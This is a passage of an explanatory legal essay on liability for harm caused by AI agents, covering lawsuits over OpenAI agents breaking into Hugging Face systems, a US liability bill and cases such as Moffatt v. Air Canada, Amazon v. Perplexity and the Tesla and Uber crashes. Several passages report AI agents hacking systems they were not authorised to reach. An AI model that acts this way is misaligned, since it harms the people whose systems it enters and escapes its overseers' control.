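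These definitions depend on what the agent believes, which matters in another set of incidents. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models also entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests in 2026, after Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. A model that believed this may have thought it was attacking a simulation. It would then have intended to enter the machine it was attacking, but not a real company's system. The Hugging Face agents that described their own plan as hacking are harder to excuse in this way.

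A finding that the agents intended the access would weaken the claim that nobody intended anything, but it would not show that anyone at OpenAI intended it. To convict or fine the company on that basis, a court would need a rule that attributes the agents' intention to the company, much as the law sometimes does with an employee's.

### The two suits against OpenAI

The two plaintiffs describe the same attack but accuse OpenAI of knowing different things.

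| | LASST | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unfair competition, relying on the state's hacking law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| What OpenAI allegedly knew | Its agents were getting into computers without permission, or it chose not to find out | Its models were dangerous and its safeguards were inadequate |
| What the plaintiff wants | An injunction and legal fees | An injunction, civil penalties and an end to the nuisance |

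California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can prove that a practice is unlawful by showing that it breaks another law. LASST relies on this rule to invoke the hacking statute. It also argues that making everyone else bear the consequences of OpenAI's unsafe decisions is unfair in itself, which would not require proof that anyone knew about the access.

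LASST has to show that it suffered a loss of its own, even though it was not hacked. Bot Mutiny reports LASST's answer, which is that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and others about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where it found that an organisation can lose money or property in the relevant sense when it diverts staff time to counter a business practice. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, has said that the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

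In a statement, OpenAI's spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident" but LASST's suit "completely without merit", without specifying which part OpenAI disputes. Knowledge and standing seem to be the easiest parts to challenge.

The California Attorney General does not need LASST's kind of standing, and he alleges a state of mind that is easier to prove. He says OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Whether OpenAI misled people depends on what it told them and what it was doing, so that claim does not depend on the agents' intentions.

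His complaint also describes the models as unpredictable, and OpenAI's lawyers may ask how an attack by an unpredictable model could have been foreseeable. But the details need not be foreseeable, as with the Law Commission's household robot.

The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any incidents OpenAI knew about before July would be powerful evidence that it had been warned. Incidents that happened or were discovered later would support an injunction by showing that the danger continues, but they would not show what OpenAI knew when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

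LASST's lawyers have since widened the campaign. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Whitmer and others filed on 12 November, four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to an Australian government health database. The Attorney General plays down the agents' independence, but these plaintiffs stress that the models acted without human intervention. Either description can help a plaintiff, because independence makes it harder to prove that anyone at the company knew of a particular attack but easier to argue that the company should not have run such systems without better controls.

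### Replacing intent with recklessness and reasonable safeguards

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. The next day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

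The bill would amend the CFAA and set different standards of liability for operators and developers. Operators, whom the bill calls deployers, would be liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. Both the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

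Under either standard, a prosecutor would no longer have to find a person who intended the access, which would remove the first premise from the argument that nobody committed the crime. A deployer's liability would depend on what it knew about its agent and what it did in response.

The wording of the standard for deployers affects whose recklessness a court must assess. In 葉's account, the operator must know that the agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss. If the recklessness had to be the agent's, courts would again have to ask what goes on in the mind of a machine. Hawley's phrase "reckless deployment" applies the test to the deployer's choices, which a jury can assess.

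The developer's standard is closer to negligence. Almost any leading model can now hack to some extent, so developers could rarely deny that they should have known of the risk. Most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could point out that it meant to isolate its tests from the internet, and a prosecutor would reply that it had weakened the models' own safeguards while relying on that isolation. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record their reasons for every such decision, since a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. A sound analysis would also help under a reasonable-safeguards test.

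Imprisoning people for carelessness is controversial, because criminal law usually reserves serious penalties for people who at least knew they were taking a risk. But the US Clean Water Act makes it a crime to pollute rivers through negligence, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. Murphy wants executives to face possible jail time if their products cause damage. A compromise would keep the developer's negligence standard for civil claims and require recklessness for criminal charges.

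Ohm would go further when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. He recommended strict liability for developers and deployers in those cases, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. A hospital patient's family would then not have to argue about whether the safeguards were adequate. For a break-in that costs a supplier money, he relies more on existing civil law and a new right for consumers to sue.

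Some Republicans oppose the bill because they fear that regulation would help China. Even if it passed, prosecutors could not use the new offences against OpenAI for the July attack, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

Under the bill, the vendor in a case like the purchasing agent's would have trouble showing that its safeguards were reasonable if its engineers had seen the agent use stray passwords in 30 of 100 test runs and released it without blocking this. The retailer would be reckless if it knew of those results and still let the agent run unsupervised, but probably not if the vendor had not shared them. Neither company could defend itself by proving that the agent had made its own decision.

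## When an AI's act counts as the company's own

Many civil claims do not require proof that anyone intended the harm, but the injured party still has to link the software's act to somebody who can pay. In the purchasing case, the supplier could argue that the software was the retailer's instrument, so the login was the retailer's own act. It could also compare the agent to an employee, whose wrongs an employer pays for. If the harm came from words, such as a false accusation that the agent emailed to other suppliers, the supplier could argue that the retailer made the statement.

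### What each theory requires

The instrument theory treats what software does as the act of the company using it, just as a builder who drops a beam with a crane is treated as having dropped it. The injured party must still prove the rest of the claim, such as carelessness, so the company is not liable for everything that goes wrong. The theory also leaves open whose instrument the software is. The retailer set the purchasing agent's goal, but the vendor built the agent and may run it on its own servers.

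Vicarious liability can be harder on companies. It covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully, and often even if it had forbidden what they did. A delivery driver is a full moral agent, but the employer is still liable for the whole loss when the driver carelessly injures someone at work. A company would therefore gain nothing by proving that its AI agent has as much agency as a person if the law then treated the AI as an employee.

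The comparison with employees has two weak points. First, vicarious liability requires that the employee committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court would have to ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. Second, people who hire an independent contractor, such as a plumber with her own business, are usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. The main difference between contractors and employees is how much control the hirer has over the way they work, so a retailer might argue that a purchasing agent left to find its own methods is more like a contractor. But an injured party can sue a contractor, who often has insurance, and nobody can collect money from the agent. The retailer can also change the agent's instructions at any time, which is more control than most employers have.

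The own-statement theory comes from the law on publishing. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier contrasts a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints, with a phone company, which is not responsible for what callers say. He thinks a company whose AI rewrites other people's words is acting like the newspaper.

### Why a program is not an agent in US law

US courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. A computer program is not a person and cannot consent, so the Restatement classes programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. An unexpected malfunction does not change this, so the purchasing agent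 would still be a tool even if its login surprised everyone at the retailer.

The drafters described programs this way "at present", which allowed for a different view later. But their definition doesn't depend on how capable a program is, so a much better purchasing agent would still not be a person under it.

Some writers want the law to apply the results of agency law to AI anyway. Schneier argues that a company would be liable for the mistakes of human writers it hired and bound by a contract its human agent signed, so the same should be true when software does the work. Like Ayres and Balkin, he thinks companies should not be able to avoid liability by replacing people with software. The analogy covers only the company's responsibility to outsiders, whereas a human agent also owes duties to the company and can be personally liable to outsiders.

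Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center prefer to compare AI systems to animals. According to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), they take their categories from medieval English law and sort systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for the system | Nobody clearly can |
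|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls remain responsible, no matter how clever the dog is. The wolf category is more troubling, because a company might seem to escape responsibility by losing control of a dangerous system. A company that loses control should not be better off than one that keeps it. Farrar describes the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents in that attack had an obvious owner, and two plaintiffs are already suing that owner.

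### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the decision people cite most often against the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. It comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date the airline issued their ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel.

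Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. The tribunal calculated that the bereavement fares would have been C$979.48 and awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers, so this argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so he did not need to compare it to staff. He also held that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page.

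Rivers did not assess how autonomous the chatbot was. Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so he described chatbots only in general terms. By his reasoning, a more autonomous chatbot would still have been part of the website.

How the chatbot worked could still have mattered, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, although he had no evidence about how the airline had tested it. An airline that could show months of careful testing might have done better, but it would have been defending its own conduct rather than blaming the chatbot.

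The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) describes the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a small step, because earlier cases had already held people liable for automated tools that followed fixed programs. It is also a small-claims decision, which does not bind other courts.

### Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, Google displayed an AI-written summary at the top of its results for a search combining a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, then listed its supposed methods and advised readers what to do. The first source Google displayed did not mention the publisher. The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies.

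On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for this kind of harm. A search engine that only lists links is indirectly responsible, so it doesn't have to act until someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. A directly responsible party can face an injunction without being at fault.

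The court therefore considered whether the AI's text was independent of the websites, rather than whether the AI was independent of Google. This changed the outcome, because the more lenient rule for search engines would probably have applied if the AI had merely displayed other people's pages. The court said that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. The text was therefore more clearly Google's own statement the more of it the AI had composed.

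Google replied that users could check the links and knew better than to trust AI blindly. The judges were unconvinced, reasoning that newspapers can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it, and that the summary read as a complete answer with no warning that it might be wrong. The judges also said a summary that readers had to check link by link would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. Rivers had similarly seen no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another.

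The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to stop publishing a false claim that took some work to disprove. The court closed this gap by holding the company that offered the AI responsible for its output.

The ruling was only a preliminary decision about an injunction, and a claim for damages in Germany would normally require fault. Google said it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Vetrugno cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as evidence that German courts are converging on the same result. But the courts relied on different laws, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the agreement may not last.

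### Workday and the employers who use it

Many employers use Workday's software to screen job applications. Derek Mobley repeatedly applied for jobs through it without success, and in February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers, which made his case harder because the main federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and Workday was not offering him a job.

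But those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen explains in *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers in the sense the law required, according to KMK Law's *Outsourcing Hiring Won’t Outsource Risk*.

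The "agent" in this case is the company, Workday. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a summary of a law firm's analysis, mistakenly describes Workday's screening tool as the employers' agent. The tool is not a defendant, and it could not be anyone's agent under the Restatement's definition.

Judge Lin focused on the job Workday did. Employers have traditionally decided which candidates to reject and which to interview, and Mobley plausibly alleged that they had delegated this job to Workday. If they had paid a recruitment firm to read the applications and reject half of them, the firm would have been their agent. She saw no reason to treat Workday differently just because software did the reading.

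She did ask how much the software decided. Workday argued that it had only supplied a tool for applying the employers' criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she answered that the software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and was not simply applying the criteria "in a rote way". Another law firm, Akin, thinks her ruling relied heavily on how much authority the AI had (*Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). That seems right. If the program had merely sorted candidates by a grade each employer had chosen, the employers would still have made the decisions, and Workday would have had a much better chance of getting the claim dismissed.

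The answer probably changed the outcome, but it made the vendor's position worse. The software's role in decisions was evidence that employers had handed a function to Workday, and Workday's use of human screeners would have been equally good evidence. Workday became another possible defendant for Mobley because of the function it performed, not because of any agency in the software. The employers' liability did not shrink, since an employer that delegates its hiring still has to obey discrimination law.

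Seyfarth doubts that most employers would say they delegate decisions to Workday, and employers may produce evidence that their own staff make the choices. No court has yet decided whether employers delegate these decisions. In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 she had largely denied Workday's latest attempt to dismiss amended claims. The law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural. Workday may still win at trial, either because it was not an agent or because its software did not discriminate.

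### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping assistant

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to do this. Perplexity also declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking statute (the CFAA) and Section 502, the California law that LASST later used against OpenAI.

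The case seemed likely to decide whether a customer's permission covers what the customer's AI agent does on another company's site. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney thought it did not. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that she treated the customer's consent and Amazon's authorisation as separate requirements, and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

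The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August without deciding whether the customer's permission was enough. It held that the customers, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also feared that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary shoppers, and courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

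This is the instrument theory, which cannot settle a case until someone decides whose instrument the software is. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded from this that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). But the same facts could support the view that Perplexity was operating the tool. A software industry association supporting Amazon argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

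The judges therefore considered how autonomous the assistant was, but only to establish how it depended on people and servers. Greater autonomy would not have made it a person under the statute, though it might have affected which company or customer the court treated as having accessed the site. The court's choice benefited Perplexity without shifting any of its responsibility to the assistant, since only the customers could have broken the hacking law.

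The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on these facts and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, points out that the ruling raises the question of what Amazon can do to Perplexity's users. A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's right to regulate them through its terms of service.

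Amazon has acted on that hint by filing an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It filed eleven days after the Ninth Circuit rejected its bid for a rehearing on 10 September, a decision reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon had also just blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its store. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the block displays a message saying that unauthorised AI agents violate conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to.

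The ruling would not help OpenAI much in the Hugging Face cases. Perplexity could point to customers who had sent its assistant to Amazon, while OpenAI was running its own agents in its own test. If those agents were tools, OpenAI was the one using them, although LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

In the purchasing case, the vendor could cite the Ninth Circuit to argue that the retailer accessed the supplier's system. The retailer would reply that Comet's customers had asked for help on Amazon, whereas the retailer had never mentioned the supplier's system. If a court accepted that reply, the software would still be a tool rather than a party acting on its own account, so the court would look for another person or company behind the login. The most obvious candidate would be the vendor, especially if its servers had been sending instructions to the agent.

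## Dividing fault between driver and manufacturer

Even if the purchasing agent is only a tool, a court may have to decide how much of the loss each company should bear. Courts have had the most practice with this problem in car crash cases. Engineers already grade cars by how much of the driving they do, and American juries divide the blame for crashes by percentage.

### The six levels of driving automation

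SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes the scale from which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took their levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road all the time and corrects mistakes |
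| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions and gets to safety if something goes wrong | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for responsibility, because at level 3 the system takes over watching the road from the human. At level 2, the person behind the wheel is still the driver, even if the car steers itself for an hour without a mistake.

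SAE says that manufacturers assign the levels according to what they designed a feature to do, so the scale does not measure how autonomous the feature is in practice. A prototype designed for level 4 is still level 4 even if it needs human help every few minutes. The scale therefore provides little of the evidence that premise 2 needs. It is more useful for establishing which tasks the manufacturer left to the human.

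### How a Florida jury divided the blame

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns percentages of fault that add up to 100, and an injured person's own share reduces what they recover. In Florida, each of the other parties generally pays only its own share, and jurors can assign a share to someone who is not on trial.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided fault between a driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road, but he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside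 the Tahoe. She died and he was badly injured.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault. Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* reports the company's claim that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, blamed choices Tesla had made long before the crash. The broadcaster DW quotes him as saying Tesla designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but "deliberately chose not to restrict drivers from using it elsewhere", while its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed the system drove better than humans.

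The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, which left no share for Autopilot itself. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* explains that jurors blamed Tesla's technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him that the road was ending. These are faults in a product, and the jury held the company that designed it responsible.

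Neither side gained anything by describing Autopilot as an agent. Tesla wanted the jury to think that the software had done very little and the driver nearly everything, whereas Air Canada seemed to suggest the opposite about its chatbot. A company can try to reduce its share of the fault by exaggerating its product's independence or by minimising the product's role, depending on who else it can blame.

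### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett breaks this down into $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes a third of it, near enough:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The victims cannot collect McGee's share, the other $86.43 million, from Tesla. *Tesla partly liable in Florida Autopilot trial, jury awards $329M in damages* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that they had sued McGee separately. The $329 million in that headline is the full $129 million plus punitive damages, before McGee's share is subtracted.

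Punitive damages punish a defendant and are not meant to compensate for a loss. The jury imposed $200 million of them on Tesla alone, so nobody multiplied that figure by 33%:

$42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

This is why reports give the total as either $242 million or $243 million. Only the compensatory damages were a fixed sum for the jury to divide, because the punitive damages were for Tesla's own conduct.

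The parties also disagree about whether the 33% should affect punitive damages. Before the trial, they agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla thinks this means three times its own share, for a total of about $172 million, whereas the victims' side thinks it means three times the full $129 million. The victims' reading would set the limit at $387 million, which would not reduce the award.

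The disagreement affects how much money each percentage point of fault is worth. On the victims' reading, Tesla saves $1.29 million for each point assigned to someone else. On Tesla's reading, it saves $5.16 million, because punitive damages also fall by three times the first amount. If a jury could have moved ten points from Tesla to Autopilot, the victims would have lost $12.9 million or $51.6 million, depending on the reading, and could not have recovered it from the software.

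Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argue that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had stalled in committee in March.

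### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. She was looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact and looked up only about a second before it.

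The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. When the software detected the danger, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and had recently reduced the crew from two people to one.

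The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works without their help.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez, Uber's employee, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Only Vasquez was convicted, though Uber did not escape all responsibility, since it reached a private settlement with some of Herzberg's relatives.

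### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been a "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a moral crumple zone, a human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. The human is usually the operator closest to the accident, who had only limited control over what the system did.

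Blaming the nearest human is sometimes right, so the description fits only if that person gets more blame than their control justifies. Vasquez had more control than the description suggests. The Board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. Watching the road was also Vasquez's whole job. She was at fault, and calling her a scapegoat would ignore that.

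The comparison with Uber is more troubling. The company decided to rely on one person's attention, removed two of the backups for it, and knew or should have known that attention fades during hours of uneventful driving. Uber controlled nearly everything that made Vasquez's use of the brake pedal so important. Part of the reason they were treated differently is that it is easier under criminal law to convict a person for one careless act than a company for a series of poor decisions, but that doesn't make the outcome fair.

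McGee fits Elish's description less well. He chose the speed, reached for the phone and kept his foot on the accelerator, so giving him two thirds of the fault seems reasonable. If the jury had accepted Tesla's account, he would have borne all the fault, including the part that came from Tesla's decision to let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests the verdict should warn Tesla that its "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. Based on their vignette studies, Awad and colleagues had feared that jurors would be too lenient on carmakers in cases like this, where a human shared the mistake. These jurors did hold Tesla partly responsible, though one verdict cannot refute that concern.

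### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead assigns responsibility for the driving before any crash happens. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" if its equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act does not use SAE's six levels. The government can authorise a car for automated use if the car can travel autonomously, safely and legally on particular kinds of road and in particular circumstances.

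Someone who sits in the driving seat while an authorised feature is driving becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light while she is reading a book, she is not guilty of running it.

The immunity does not cover her own condition, so she would still commit an offence if she were drunk. It also does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. She loses the immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car to make it drive itself somewhere the authorisation doesn't allow.

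The most important limit on her immunity applies when the car signals her to take over, which Parliament calls a transition demand. The government must set requirements designed to give her enough time to prepare and take control. If she ignores the demand and the time runs out, she is responsible for what follows, as an ordinary driver would be. But the car must also be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. If it fails to meet that requirement and an offence results, she keeps her immunity.

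She also has some protection after taking over. Suppose the car drifts into the wrong lane and hands control back to her, and a second later she commits an offence because of where it left her. She is not guilty if she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in that position. These rules make it much harder to turn her into a moral crumple zone, because a company cannot shift the blame to her just by handing back control.

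### The company that answers instead

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other legal person named on a public register. The law firm Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* gives the manufacturer as an example. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the car driving safely and legally, and it must have the money and competence to do so.

If nobody is in a position to drive a car, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The operator might be a taxi company that runs cars another company built, much as the retailer runs the vendor's purchasing agent.

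| Who or what is driving | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| A person, with or without driver assistance | The driver |
| An authorised feature, with a person in the driving seat | The self-driving entity |
| An authorised feature, with nobody in a position to drive | The self-driving entity, unless the operator's failure was the whole cause |

The car does not appear in the right-hand column. More automation moves responsibility from the user to a company, and sometimes from one company to another. The conclusion of the four-premise argument is therefore half right about this Act. The user is responsible for less, but the developer is responsible for more because its product drives without supervision.

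Under the Act, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence if an individual were in control of it. The company bears the consequences, even though this phrase seems to blame the car. The government can order the company to prevent a repetition, make it compensate other road users or fine it, and can also suspend the car's authorisation.

These are civil penalties, so criminal responsibility does not fully transfer from the user to the company. A human who kills somebody by dangerous driving can go to prison. If an authorised car drove the same way, the user-in-charge would be immune and the company would normally face orders and fines. Companies and their managers can commit separate crimes by hiding or falsifying safety information. Anyone who thinks road deaths call for criminal punishment may see a responsibility gap here. Parliament chose this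 gap, and victims can still pursue the company.

### How much of the Act is in force

Nobody in Britain has this immunity yet. The sections on the user-in-charge, the self-driving entity and the penalties were not in force as of 12 June 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS says it expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027. Parliament has to approve a statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any car, and ministers were still consulting on that statement in September 2026.

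Most of the rules on permits for driverless taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026. Restrictions on marketing will follow on 7 January 2027, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Companies will then be barred from advertising a car to British consumers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. "Autopilot" is not among the eight protected terms. A broader offence of confusing drivers about what a car can do might cover it, but is not yet in force.

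Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 without using the new permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that they used the older rules for private hire cars, under which a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible even while the software drives. The cars still had these drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Fully driverless passenger services run in several American and Chinese cities, but the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that none had launched in Europe.

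London's drivers are in much the same position as Vasquez, though they have a warning she didn't have. Whether it is fair to hold them responsible depends on how often the software needs correcting, how much time it leaves them to react, and what Uber and Wayve do to keep them alert.

### Applying the driving rules to other AI agents

A law for purchasing agents could borrow a good deal from the UK Act. It could require a named company to answer for each agent, and could authorise the agent to work only in certain systems. A retailer that disabled the vendor's controls so the agent could work in other systems would lose its protection, just as a driver who tampers with a car does.

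The definition of a traffic infraction would be harder to borrow. When officials ask whether an individual driving in the same way would have committed an offence, they must assume that nothing can be proved about that individual's state of mind. This works on the roads because running a red light is an offence whatever the driver was thinking. Hacking laws, however, generally require intent or knowledge, so if legislators copied the definition unchanged, the login to the supplier's system would probably not count as an infraction, and the named company would not be responsible for it. Legislators would have to define the forbidden act without reference to state of mind, for example as entering a system without its owner's permission.

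## Laws that assign responsibility by role

The UK's driving law makes a named company responsible for a self-driving car even when nobody is supervising it. Several newer laws and bills similarly assign duties for AI in general to whoever develops, sells, modifies or uses a system. Who owes these duties depends little on the system's degree of agency.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, enacted as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is the most direct example. It applies to any civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. That includes a model's developer, a firm that retrains the model, a business that deploys it and even a private customer who gives it a task. None of them may argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law's definition of AI covers systems with any level of autonomy.

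Defendants may still use any other defence, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". An AI system is not a person, and a defendant who called it an "entity" to assign it a share of the fault would be making the forbidden argument in other words.

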